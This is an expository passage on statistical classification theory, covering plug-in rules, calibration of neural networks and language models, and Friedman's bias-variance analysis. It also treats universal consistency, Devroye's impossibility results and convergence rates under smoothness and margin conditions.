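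The symbol 1{…} equals 1 where the statement in braces is true and 0 elsewhere. The estimate η̂ affects the excess error only by determining h, so the distance between η̂ and η does not matter as long as both are on the same side of 1/2.

The table shows how large an estimation error must be to change the chosen class for each of the three groups of e-mail, and how much that change raises the probability of misclassification.

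| Group | Share of e-mails | η | Error that changes the answer | Extra mistakes per message in the group | Rise in the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 too low | 0.90 | 45 points |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 too low | 0.20 | 6 points |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 too high | 0.60 | 12 points |

A small error in the estimate can change the answer for group B, but a wrong answer there adds few mistakes, because 40% of its messages are good mail and would be misclassified even with the right answer. A wrong answer would add many more mistakes in group A, but only a very poor estimate would cause one.

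Suppose one designer estimates the spam probabilities of the three groups as 0.55, 0.90 and 0.45. The mean absolute error, weighted by group size, is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.34. All three estimates are on the right side of 1/2, so the excess error is zero. A second designer's estimates are 0.95, 0.48 and 0.20. Two of them are exact and the third is 0.12 too low, so the mean absolute error is 0.036, about a ninth of the first designer's. But the second designer's filter is worse, because it classifies group B as "not spam" and so has an excess error of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

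The size of the estimation error still limits the damage. If h and h* disagree at x, then 1/2 lies between η̂(x) and η(x). The estimate is therefore off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|, which is half of |2η(x) − 1|. Replacing |2η − 1| in the identity by 2|η̂ − η|, which is at least as large wherever the answers differ, gives

L(h) − L* ≤ 2 E|η̂(X) − η(X)|.

The bound is 0.072 for the second designer, close to the actual excess error of 0.06, but 0.68 for the first designer, whose actual excess error is 0. The factor of 2 cannot be smaller, because if the estimate for group B were just under 0.5 and the other two were exact, the mean absolute error would be 0.03 and the excess error would be twice that, 0.06.

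A similar bound holds for more than two classes. Suppose that the plug-in rule answers j at some input where the Bayes classifier answers k. The estimate for j is then at least as high as the estimate for k, so

P(k|x) − P(j|x) ≤ [P(k|x) − P̂(k|x)] + [P̂(j|x) − P(j|x)].

The loss at x is at most the sum of the estimation errors for these two classes. Errors in the other classes' estimates affect the loss only if they give one of those classes the highest estimated probability.

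If the average estimation error shrinks to zero, the bound guarantees that the excess error does too. But a classifier can perform well without accurate estimates. Nowak sums this up as "classification is easier than regression", where regression means estimating η itself.

### Calibration and accuracy

The first designer's filter makes the best possible decisions, but its probabilities are misleading. Messages with an estimate of 0.55 are spam 95% of the time, when calibrated estimates would make it 55%. A simple measure of calibration error is the average, over all messages, of the gap between a message's estimate and the actual proportion of spam among messages with that estimate.

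The table adds two more sets of estimates for the same mail. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for spam and 0 for other mail.

| Estimates for A, B and C | Calibration error | Brier score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.20 (the true values) | 0 | 0.128 | 18.5% |
| 0.95, 0.44, 0.44 | 0 | 0.147 | 24.5% |
| 0.695, 0.695, 0.695 | 0 | 0.212 | 30.5% |
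| 0.95, 0.48, 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.132 | 24.5% |
| 0.55, 0.90, 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.247 | 18.5% |

The third row gives every message the overall proportion of spam, 69.5%. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they do not help to sort the mail, because the filter labels everything "spam". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the similar example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. The second row belongs to a filter that cannot tell group B from group C. Spam makes up 44% of the two groups together, so its estimates are calibrated too.

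The Brier score avoids this weakness. It equals the mean squared error of the estimates plus a constant (0.128 here), so only the true probabilities minimise it. The first designer's estimates, in the last row, have the worst Brier score in the table but the lowest possible error rate.

Calibration does guarantee that the plug-in rule's error rate equals the average of min(η̂, 1 − η̂), which, as with calibrated soft labels, is the lowest error rate possible for anyone who sees only the estimates. For the second row this average is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.245, which is the actual error rate. A user can therefore calculate how often such a filter errs without labelling any new messages. The same calculation for the first designer's estimates gives 34.5%, but the actual error rate is 18.5%.

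The probabilities also matter when the threshold is not 1/2. Suppose that deleting a good message is four times as bad as letting a spam message through. The threshold is then 4/5, and the best filter deletes only group A. For every 100 messages, it deletes 2.5 good ones and misses 22 spam messages, a loss of 2.5 × 4 + 22 = 32 units. The second designer's estimates lead to this filter. The first designer's estimates lead to a filter that deletes group B and keeps group A, with a loss of 12 × 4 + 51.5 = 99.5 units. Deleting nothing would give a loss of 69.5 units.

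For costs l0 and l1 and the threshold t = l0/(l0 + l1), the identity becomes

excess cost = (l0 + l1) E[ |η(X) − t| · 1{the two decisions differ} ].

With l0 = l1 = 1, this is the identity for the excess error. Estimates close to η are good for every threshold, but others can be good enough for one threshold and useless for another.

### Confidence in neural networks

For a neural network with many classes, practitioners usually examine the confidence, which is the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. A network is calibrated in this sense if the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the test cases into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

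ECE = Σ_b w_b |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here w_b is the share of test cases in bin b, acc_b the proportion of right answers in it, and conf_b its average confidence.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the accurate networks of the time were badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A much older five-layer design made more mistakes, but its ECE was 4.9%.

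Guo and colleagues suggested that minimising the training loss, cross-entropy, can make a network overconfident. A network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on a training image from 0.010 to 0.001. On a new image, the same increase in the probability of a wrong class raises the loss from at least 4.6 to at least 6.9. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test images rose.

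Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores z_k of a network by one positive number T before converting them into probabilities:

q_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

Temperature scaling uses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases the network did not train on. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. With two classes and T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Dividing the scores by T does not change which one is largest, so the network's answers and error rate stay the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

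A more flexible correction, which multiplies the 100 scores by a full matrix of fitted weights, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it has thousands of parameters and overfits the small set of labelled cases. The correction with a single number worked so well that it suggests the network was overconfident to a similar degree everywhere.

For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong decision. The second designer's estimate of 0.48 for group B stays below 1/2 whatever T is. Platt scaling also adds a fitted constant to the score, so it can move an estimate across 1/2, which can correct a decision or make it wrong.

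Later measurements do not support a general rule that more accurate networks are more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best of a newer generation of image classifiers, such as the Vision Transformer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that this trend had since reversed, with newer networks worse calibrated because they were underconfident. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the newer ConvNeXt was underconfident, with an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so most of the difference between them came from the scale of their scores.

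Classifiers simpler than large networks can also be overconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large sample and few parameters.

A language model uses the plug-in rule when it answers a multiple-choice question by selecting the option with the highest probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the ECE by 0.131. The smallest Gemma model's accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to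 0.38. Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When asked how likely an answer was to be true, the models were on average 15.8 points more confident if it was presented as their own than if it was presented as a user's.

An average can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for a numerical confidence in each answer. Across all tests, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles, of which they solved 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

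Recalibration can remove such errors without improving a model's answers. *BAS* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that language models often get wrong, isotonic calibration of the stated confidences cut the ECE from typically 60–90% to a few percent. The answers, and therefore the number of mistakes, did not change.

Confidence estimates can be useful for ranking even if the numbers are wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. When a conjecture the model settled was paired with one it failed to settle, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of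 the time. This figure, the AUC, depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all would not change it.

A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate, so the probabilities have to be checked separately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of benchmark scores but no measure of calibration in the public reports on nine recent families of language models. They also cite an argument that common benchmarks encourage overconfidence, because these give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can then raise the score but never lower it, as under the 0/1 loss when the classifier has to answer.

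### Bias and variance at the decision boundary

So far the estimates have been fixed numbers. In practice η̂(x) depends on the training sample, and another sample of the same size would have given another estimate. Two quantities describe how the estimates at an input x vary over possible samples. The bias is the difference between their average, E η̂(x), and the true η(x). The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. For the probabilities themselves, the two simply add up:

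expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, showed that they affect decisions in a different way. Averaged over training samples, the chance of a mistake at x is

min(η, 1 − η) + |2η − 1| × P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)),

and only the last factor depends on the estimates. If they follow a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation s, then for an input with η > 1/2 this factor is

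P(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≈ Φ( (1/2 − E η̂(x)) / s ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The true probability η does not appear on the right-hand side. It determines which answer is best, and after that the chance of a wrong decision depends only on which side of 1/2 the average estimate lies, how far away it is and how much the estimates vary.

For example, the proportion of spam among 25 labelled messages from group B has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.098. The formula gives a 15% chance of a wrong decision, close to the exact calculation for 25 labels. The next table applies the formula to five imaginary estimators for group B.

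| Average estimate | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.0029 | 0.6% |
| 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.0244 | 58% |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.0148 | 84% |

The second estimator is biased by 0.2 and has five times the squared error of the first, which is unbiased. But its bias is away from the boundary, so it almost never gives the wrong answer. The third is biased towards the boundary but hardly varies, and it also makes fewer wrong decisions than the first. The last two have averages on the wrong side of 1/2. For them, a smaller variance leads to more wrong decisions, because the fourth estimator varies enough to sometimes fall on the right side.

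Friedman calls the signed distance of the average estimate from 1/2 the "boundary bias", which is negative when the average is on the correct side. When it is negative, reducing the variance enough brings the error rate down to the Bayes error, however large the ordinary bias. When it is positive, reducing the variance enough makes the decision wrong for practically every sample. Bagging trains a classifier on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results, which reduces the variance but leaves the bias almost unchanged. It therefore makes good classifiers better and can make bad ones worse.

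In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos objects that Friedman's analysis defines bias and variance for the probabilities but not for the decisions. In Domingos's version, the main prediction is the class that most training samples lead to. A method is biased at x if its main prediction differs from the Bayes classifier's, and its variance is the proportion of samples that lead to any other class. With two classes and 0/1 loss, variance increases the error where the method is unbiased and reduces it where the method is biased. The two analyses give the same error rates. For the first estimator in the table, Domingos's formula gives 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.432, and Friedman's gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.432. Domingos concludes that variance does less harm under 0/1 loss than under squared error, which helps to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees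 can do well with little data.

### Friedman's simulations with nearest neighbours

K nearest neighbours shows the effect clearly because k controls the balance between bias and variance. In Friedman's first simulation, each case has 20 features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The class is 1 if the first feature is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the other 19 features are irrelevant and the Bayes error is zero. For each sample size, Friedman looked for the k with the lowest squared error in the estimated probabilities and the k with the lowest classification error.

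With 100 training cases, the squared error and the classification error were both 0.165. With 12,800, the squared error had only halved, to 0.083, while the classification error had fallen to 0.013. At that size, the best k was 17 for estimating the probabilities but 7,953 for making the decisions, which means each decision was a vote among 62% of the sample.

Such a huge neighbourhood works because of symmetry. If the first feature of an input x is below 1/2, every point on the other side of the boundary has a mirror image on x's side that is closer to x. The neighbourhood therefore contains more of x's side than of the other, however large it is. The estimate for x is close to 1/2, far from the true probability of 0, but on average it is below 1/2. Because it averages thousands of cases, it varies so little that it is nearly always below 1/2.

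Irrelevant features also increased the classification error proportionally less than the squared error. With 12,800 cases, going from 2 features to 20 multiplied the squared error by 36, from 0.0023 to 0.083, and the classification error by 6, from 0.0022 to 0.013.

The advantage disappears if the classes are not equally common. The second simulation has the same boundary, but class 1 has three times as many cases as class 0. Class 1 cases are therefore three times as dense near the boundary, so class 1 gets most of the votes when more than a quarter of a neighbourhood's volume lies on its side. As a result, the average estimate for many class 0 inputs is on the wrong side of 1/2, and a larger k makes this worse. The best classifier used k = 9 and erred on 10.5% of cases, compared with 1.3% when the classes were balanced.

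Changing the threshold removes most of these errors. Friedman subtracted 1/4 from every estimate before comparing it with 1/2, which is the same as predicting class 1 only when at least three-quarters of the neighbours belong to it. The error rate fell to 1.6%, with k = 4,400. The Bayes classifier's threshold for the true η is still 1/2. The shift compensates for large neighbourhoods pulling the estimates towards the overall proportion of class 1, here 3/4.

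In a third simulation, the classes are equally common but the boundary is at 3/4 instead of 1/2. Class 1 cases occupy a quarter of the space and are again three times as dense as class 0 cases. The table compares the three simulations at 12,800 training cases, with the best k in brackets.

| Simulation | Squared error of the probabilities | Classification error | Classification error after the best shift |
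|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, boundary at 1/2 | 0.083 (17) | 0.013 (7,953) | not needed |
| Classes at 3 to 1, boundary at 1/2 | 0.078 (14) | 0.105 (9) | 0.016 (4,400), shift of −0.25 |
| Equal classes, boundary at 3/4 | 0.094 (20) | 0.096 (43) | 0.018 (8,714), shift of −0.05 |

The right shift is not obvious in advance. In the third simulation, a shift of −0.25 gave more errors than no shift, and the best value changed with the sample size and the number of features. Friedman therefore recommends choosing the shift and k together by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training sample to test each combination. The figures in the table are for the best k and shift in each simulation, so a user who has to choose them from data would do somewhat worse.

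Friedman designed the simulations to be simple, with a single flat boundary and a Bayes error of zero, and warned that they might not represent many real problems, especially those with complicated boundaries. The largest values of k depend on the flat boundary. If small regions of class 1 lay inside a larger region of class 0, the class 0 cases in a neighbourhood of thousands would outvote the class 1 cases.

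### When naive Bayes classifies well

Friedman explains the success of naive Bayes in the same way. The classifier's estimates vary little from sample to sample, because each proportion comes from all the training cases of a class. Their bias can be large, but it does no harm at inputs where the average estimate is on the same side of 1/2 as the true probability.

Friedman describes the bias as over-smoothing, which pulls the estimates towards the average as in the nearest-neighbour simulations. Repeated evidence has the opposite effect and pushes them towards 0 or 1, as with the two words that always appear together. A simple case shows when this changes the answer. Suppose that every feature has an exact copy and the features are otherwise independent. Let a be the logarithm of the prior odds of spam, and s the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the features multiply these odds.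 The true log-odds are a + s, but naive Bayes counts everything twice and arrives at

a + 2s.

If the two classes are equally common, a is zero, and 2s has the same sign as s. Naive Bayes then chooses the more probable class for every message, although nearly all its probabilities are wrong. For example, it estimates 0.90 for a message whose true spam probability is 0.75.

If spam is rare, the two signs can differ, as in the mailbox with 4% spam, where counting the evidence of the word "viagra" twice changed the answer from "not spam" to "spam". As in Friedman's second simulation, the bias causes errors because the classes are unequal, and shifting the threshold can correct them. For naive Bayes, this is equivalent to changing the class priors. If the filter also squares the prior odds, from 1:24 to 1:576, its log-odds are 2a + 2s, which always has the right sign. The odds for a message with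 the word become 400:576, so the filter again answers "not spam".

Shifting the threshold cannot repair naive Bayes when it counts some evidence more often than other evidence. Suppose spam and other mail are equally common. One piece of evidence doubles the odds of spam and appears as three identical features, while another divides the odds by three and appears once. A message with both has true odds of 2/3, or a spam probability of 0.40. Naive Bayes multiplies by 2 three times, gets odds of 8/3 and estimates 0.73. A threshold above 0.73 would correct this decision, but it would also misclassify a message whose only evidence is a different, unrepeated feature that doubles the odds. Naive Bayes correctly estimates that message's spam probability as 0.67.

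### Right decisions from estimates that never converge

As the sample grows, the error rate of a plug-in rule usually approaches the Bayes error faster than the estimates approach η. Keeping only the inputs where a wrong answer has a cost, and applying a standard inequality for averages of products (Cauchy–Schwarz), turns the earlier bound into

L(h) − L* ≤ 2 √(E[(η̂(X) − η(X))²]) × √(P(h(X) ≠ h*(X) and η(X) ≠ 1/2)).

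If the estimates converge to η, both square roots shrink to zero. The second shrinks for two reasons. At inputs where η is more than a small distance ε from 1/2, choosing the less probable class requires an estimation error larger than ε, which becomes rare. Inputs closer to 1/2 than ε, but not exactly at 1/2, make up an arbitrarily small share of the population if ε is small enough. The bound on the excess error is therefore a product of two shrinking factors. How fast the second one shrinks depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary, which the margin condition limits.

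If the Bayes error is zero, every η(x) is 0 or 1, so a wrong answer requires an estimation error of at least 1/2, or a squared error of at least 1/4. The error rate is therefore at most four times the mean squared error of the probabilities. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 guarantees an error rate of at most 0.04%. The general bound guarantees only 2% for the same estimates, whose root mean squared error is 0.01.

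The estimates need not converge at all. Suppose that the input has only two possible values, a distance of 1 apart, and that each accounts for half of the population. Every case at the first value belongs to class 1, and every case at the second to class 0, so the Bayes error is zero. A kernel rule estimates η(x) by a weighted average of all the training labels, in which a case at distance r from x has the weight e^(−r²/2). At the first value, the cases of class 1 have weight 1 and those of class 0 have weight e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. As the sample grows, the estimate there approaches

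1 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.62,

and at the second value it approaches 0.38. The true probabilities are 1 and 0, and no amount of data brings the estimates any closer to them. The bound 2E|η̂ − η| stays at about 0.76, which would allow almost any error rate. Yet 0.62 and 0.38 are on the right sides of 1/2, so with enough data the rule practically never errs. The same holds for any distance between the two values, although values that are closer together need a larger sample.

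As in Friedman's simulations, this depends on the balance of the classes. If only 20% of the cases are at the first value, the estimated probability of their class approaches 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 0.29, and the rule misclassifies all of them however large the sample. Halving the width of the kernel, so that the weight becomes e^(−2r²), raises the limit to 0.65. The true probability is 1, so the estimate is still far too low, but the error rate falls to zero as the sample grows.

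## What a finite sample can and cannot guarantee

The kernel rule with a fixed width reaches the Bayes error in one two-value population and misclassifies a fifth of the cases in another. Designers don't know which population their data come from, so they want a rule that succeeds in all of them. Such rules exist, but the sample size each one needs depends on the population, and no size is large enough for every population.

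### Rules that reach the Bayes error in every population

A rule is consistent for a population if its expected error rate approaches the Bayes error L* as the sample size n grows without limit. It is universally consistent if this happens for every population. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that k nearest neighbours is universally consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Setting k = √n satisfies both conditions, giving 100 neighbours in a sample of 10,000 and 1,000 in a sample of a million.

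Each condition removes one source of error. The chance fluctuation in a vote among k labels is at most 1/(2√k), which vanishes as k grows. As k/n shrinks to zero, even the farthest of the k neighbours moves towards x, and on average the neighbours' class probabilities approach η(x). When both conditions hold, the estimates converge to η, so the excess error, which is at most twice the average estimation error, falls to zero. With a fixed k the fluctuation remains, which is why the error rate with three neighbours gets no lower than 22.2% in the e-mail example, where the Bayes error is 18.5%. Histogram classifiers are also universally consistent if their cells shrink, but slowly enough that the number of cases in a typical cell still grows without limit.

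Stone's theorem does not require η to be continuous, because for any η there is a continuous function that differs from it by as little as one likes on average. As an extreme example, suppose half of all cases belong to class 0 and have an x drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and have an x from a numbered list of all the fractions in that interval, where the i-th fraction has probability 1/2^(i+1). There are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, so η is discontinuous everywhere, but the single nearest neighbour rule is still consistent. The first ten fractions account for 99.9% of class 1, and a large sample almost certainly contains all ten, so a new class 1 case almost always has an exact match. A new class 0 case usually falls in the gaps between these fractions, where the sample has many other class 0 cases, so its nearest neighbour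 is usually class 0 too.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, in *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, extended the result beyond lists of numbers to any kind of input with a suitable distance. They assume that, for almost every x, the average of η over a ball around x approaches η(x) as the ball shrinks.

A rule that can represent any decision boundary may still fail to be consistent. *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree that always makes whichever cut removes the most mistakes. Suppose that 1% of cases fall in a square where ever narrower vertical strips alternate between the classes, and 99% fall in a second square whose four quarters alternate like a chessboard. The input determines the class, so the Bayes error is zero. Any single cut through the chessboard leaves the two classes equally common on both sides, so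 it removes no mistakes. The algorithm therefore keeps cutting strips off the first square, and it errs on at least 49.5% of cases after any number of cuts, even with unlimited data. Four well-placed cuts would reduce the error rate to 0.5%.

Even when a rule is consistent, an additional training case can also raise its expected error. Suppose that 10% of cases have x = 0 and belong to class 1, while the rest have x drawn uniformly from −1,000 to 1,000 and belong to class 0. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rate approaches zero as the training set grows, but its expected error rate rises from 18.0% with one training case to 19.1% with two.

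### No sample size is large enough for every population

In 1982 Luc Devroye proved that for every classification method, every sample size n and every ε > 0, there is a population with a Bayes error of zero in which the method's expected error rate is at least 1/2 − ε. So at any given sample size, even a consistent method can do about as badly as tossing a coin.

The proof uses the fixed-class population from the discussion of the Bayes error, with N equally common inputs and one coin toss for the class of each. A method sees n labelled cases and must then classify a new one. If the new input is not in the sample, its coin toss is independent of everything the method has seen, so the method errs with probability 1/2. The new input is absent from the sample with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. Averaged over all possible results of the N tosses, the expected error rate is therefore at least

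½ (1 − 1/N)^n.

At least one of the 2^N possible labellings must give an expected error rate at least as high as the average over all of them. With N = 100,000 inputs and n = 1,000 training cases, some labelling gives an expected error rate of at least 0.495. The argument also holds for larger samples, because N can be larger too. With 100 million training cases and 10 billion inputs, the bound is again 0.495.

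Different methods do badly on different labellings of the unfamiliar inputs. A method that answers 1 for every unfamiliar input makes no errors if they all belong to class 1, and is wrong on nearly all of them if nearly all belong to class 0. A designer who prefers one method for unfamiliar inputs is therefore relying on a belief about how the classes of different inputs are related.

Knowing how the inputs are distributed does not help. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, dividing the interval into N equal cells and tossing a coin for each cell gives the same bound. Knowing that η is smooth does not help either, because a smooth curve can follow the tosses almost everywhere if it crosses between 0 and 1 quickly enough at the edges of the cells. A useful assumption has to limit how fast η can change.

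### Convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Devroye's bad population depends on n. A designer who collects more and more data from one fixed population might still hope for a guaranteed speed, such as an excess error that eventually falls in proportion to 1/n or at least to 1/log n. No method offers one. Take any sequence a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, with a₁ at most 1/16. For every method there is a single population, with a Bayes error of zero, in which the expected error rate is at least aₙ at every sample size n. For example, the sequence could be

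aₙ = 1 / (16 + log₁₀ n).

It is still 4.5% at a million cases, and it needs 10¹⁶ cases to fall from 1/16 to 1/32.

The construction again assigns classes to inputs by coin toss, but now there are infinitely many inputs, and some are rarer than others. A sample of n cases contains at most n different inputs. The probabilities of the inputs decline so slowly that, even if the sample contains the n most common ones, the rest have a total probability of at least 8aₙ. The method is wrong about roughly half of these, so its error rate is typically around 4aₙ or more. The factor of 4 leaves room to find a single labelling that is bad for all sample sizes. The chance that random tosses give an error rate below 2aₙ at sample size n is at most e^(−2n), and these chances add up to less than 0.16 over all n. So for some labelling, there is a probability of at least 0.84 that the error rate is 2aₙ or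 above at every n, which makes the expected error rate larger than aₙ.

Universal consistency is compatible with both results because it concerns a fixed population as the sample grows. In a population of 100,000 inputs whose labels were set by coin tosses, a rule that remembers every label it has seen has an expected error rate of 49.5% at 1,000 cases, 18.4% at 100,000 and 0.3% at 500,000. Its error rate approaches zero, as it does in every other fixed population of this kind. But for any sample size fixed in advance, there is a population for which it is too small. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) call a guarantee uniform if one bound covers all populations at a given sample size, and universal if it holds for each population with constants that may depend on that population. They argue that universal guarantees match practice better, because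 a user collects more data from one source and does not face a new worst case at each sample size. However, the user cannot calculate the constants without knowing the population.

### What smoothness and a margin buy

To get a guaranteed speed one has to restrict η. The usual restriction is smoothness, with an exponent β. For β between 0 and 1, it means that for some constant c

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ c ‖x − x′‖^β

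for all pairs of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. With β = 1, η can change by at most c per unit of distance. For larger β, η must have derivatives, and the polynomial that matches η and its derivatives at x must predict η(x′) with an error of at most c‖x − x′‖^β.

The effect of smoothness shows up in a histogram. Let the cells have width h, with β at most 1. Within a cell η varies by about h^β, which is the bias. Each cell contains about nh^d cases, so the chance fluctuation is about 1/√(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and the typical estimation error is then

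δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

With two features, β = 1 and 10,000 cases, the cells are 0.1 wide and contain about 100 cases each.

The excess error can shrink faster than δ, because only errors near the decision boundary change an answer. The margin condition limits how many inputs lie there. It requires that, for some constants C and α and every t > 0,

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α.

With α = 0 the condition excludes nothing. In the example with hours of study, the share of students within t of the boundary is about 2t for small t, so α = 1. This is typical when η crosses 1/2 at a steady slope. In the e-mail example no message is within 0.10 of the boundary, so the condition holds for every α.

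Now combine the two assumptions. Where η is much farther than δ from 1/2, the plug-in rule rarely gives the wrong answer. Where it is closer, a wrong answer adds at most about 2δ to the probability of error, and such inputs make up at most Cδ^α of the population. The excess error is therefore on the order of δ^(1+α). Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, turned this argument into a theorem. For a plug-in rule that estimates η by fitting a polynomial to nearby cases, the expected excess error is at most a constant times

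n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

They also proved that no other method's guarantee shrinks faster over all such populations when αβ is at most d. The theorem refuted many statisticians' suspicion that plug-in rules were inherently slower than choosing the classifier with the fewest training mistakes.

The table shows by what factor the sample must grow to halve the guaranteed excess error.

| Features d | β = 1, no margin condition | β = 1, α = 1 | β = 2, α = 1 |
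|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 128 | 11 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | about 4.2 million | 2,048 | 64 |

The margin condition doubles the exponent, so it takes the square root of each factor in the column for β = 1. With 20 features the factor is still 2,048, so a designer with 1,000 cases would need about two million to halve the guaranteed bound on excess error. Cesa-Bianchi gives a slightly faster typical rate for β = 1 without a margin condition, n^(−1/(d+1)) instead of n^(−1/(d+2)). The lower bound of Audibert and Tsybakov shows that this faster rate cannot be guaranteed for all such populations.

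Nearest neighbours reach the same rate. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta proved this for k proportional to n^(2β/(2β+d)), which is √n for two features and β = 1. They also showed that, for any population, the vote is likely to pick the less probable class only where η is within about 1/√k of 1/2. Such bounds describe each population separately, not just the worst one.

### The other conditions behind the rate

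The rate in the table also needs a condition on the inputs. Their density must lie between two positive constants wherever inputs occur at all, and the region where they occur must not have infinitely thin spikes. Without the lower limit on the density, some regions contain few training cases and the estimates there are poor. Audibert and Tsybakov show that the best possible rate is then

n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)).

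With α = β = 1 and 20 features, halving the guarantee takes about 2,900 times the data instead of 2,048.

In *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) question a step in the proof that some method attains this slower rate, because the step seems to overlook inputs where η is exactly 1/2. They prove the same rate under a slightly stricter margin condition that also counts those inputs.

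If η stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2, the excess error falls exponentially in n, as does the chance of a wrong majority vote in group B. A smooth η can meet this condition only if a band containing no data separates the two classes, since η cannot go from 0.4 to 0.6 without passing through 1/2.

The formula also allows rates faster than 1/n when αβ exceeds β + d, but only in unusual populations. The condition makes inputs with η near 1/2 so improbable that a smooth η cannot cross 1/2 inside the region where inputs occur. It can only touch 1/2 and turn back. One example is η(x) = 1/2 − C‖x‖² on a ball in three or more dimensions, where the best answer is 0 everywhere and there is no decision boundary.

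### Why the data cannot confirm the assumptions

A designer cannot count on a sample to show whether η is smooth before relying on the rate. In the coin-toss population η is 1/2 everywhere, so it is perfectly smooth, but in the fixed-class population it jumps between 0 and 1 from one input to the next. With 10 million possible inputs, samples of 1,000 cases from the two populations look the same about 95% of the time, so any test that accepts smoothness for one will almost always accept it for the other.

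The margin condition has the same problem, since it concerns the true η near 1/2. The constants in the bound are also unknown, so even a designer who knew α and β exactly could work out how fast the bound shrinks but not its size at n = 1,000.

Measuring error rates at growing sample sizes also doesn't show whether a rule's error will converge to the Bayes error. In Cesa-Bianchi's example, the greedy tree's error levels off near 49.5% although the Bayes error is zero, and the error of a slowly converging rule can look level for a long time.

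The assumption of smoothness therefore has to come from knowledge of the subject. We can reasonably expect patients whose temperatures differ by a tenth of a degree to have similar risks, but we have no reason to expect this of patients whose telephone numbers differ by one digit.

### Structure that removes the number of features from the rate

The rates above get worse as d grows because they allow η to depend on all features jointly in any smooth way. If η has a simpler structure, far fewer cases may be enough. Zhang and colleagues assume that η is a composition of q + 1 steps. Each step produces several numbers, and each number is either the maximum of some numbers from the previous step or a function of at most r of them, with smoothness β.

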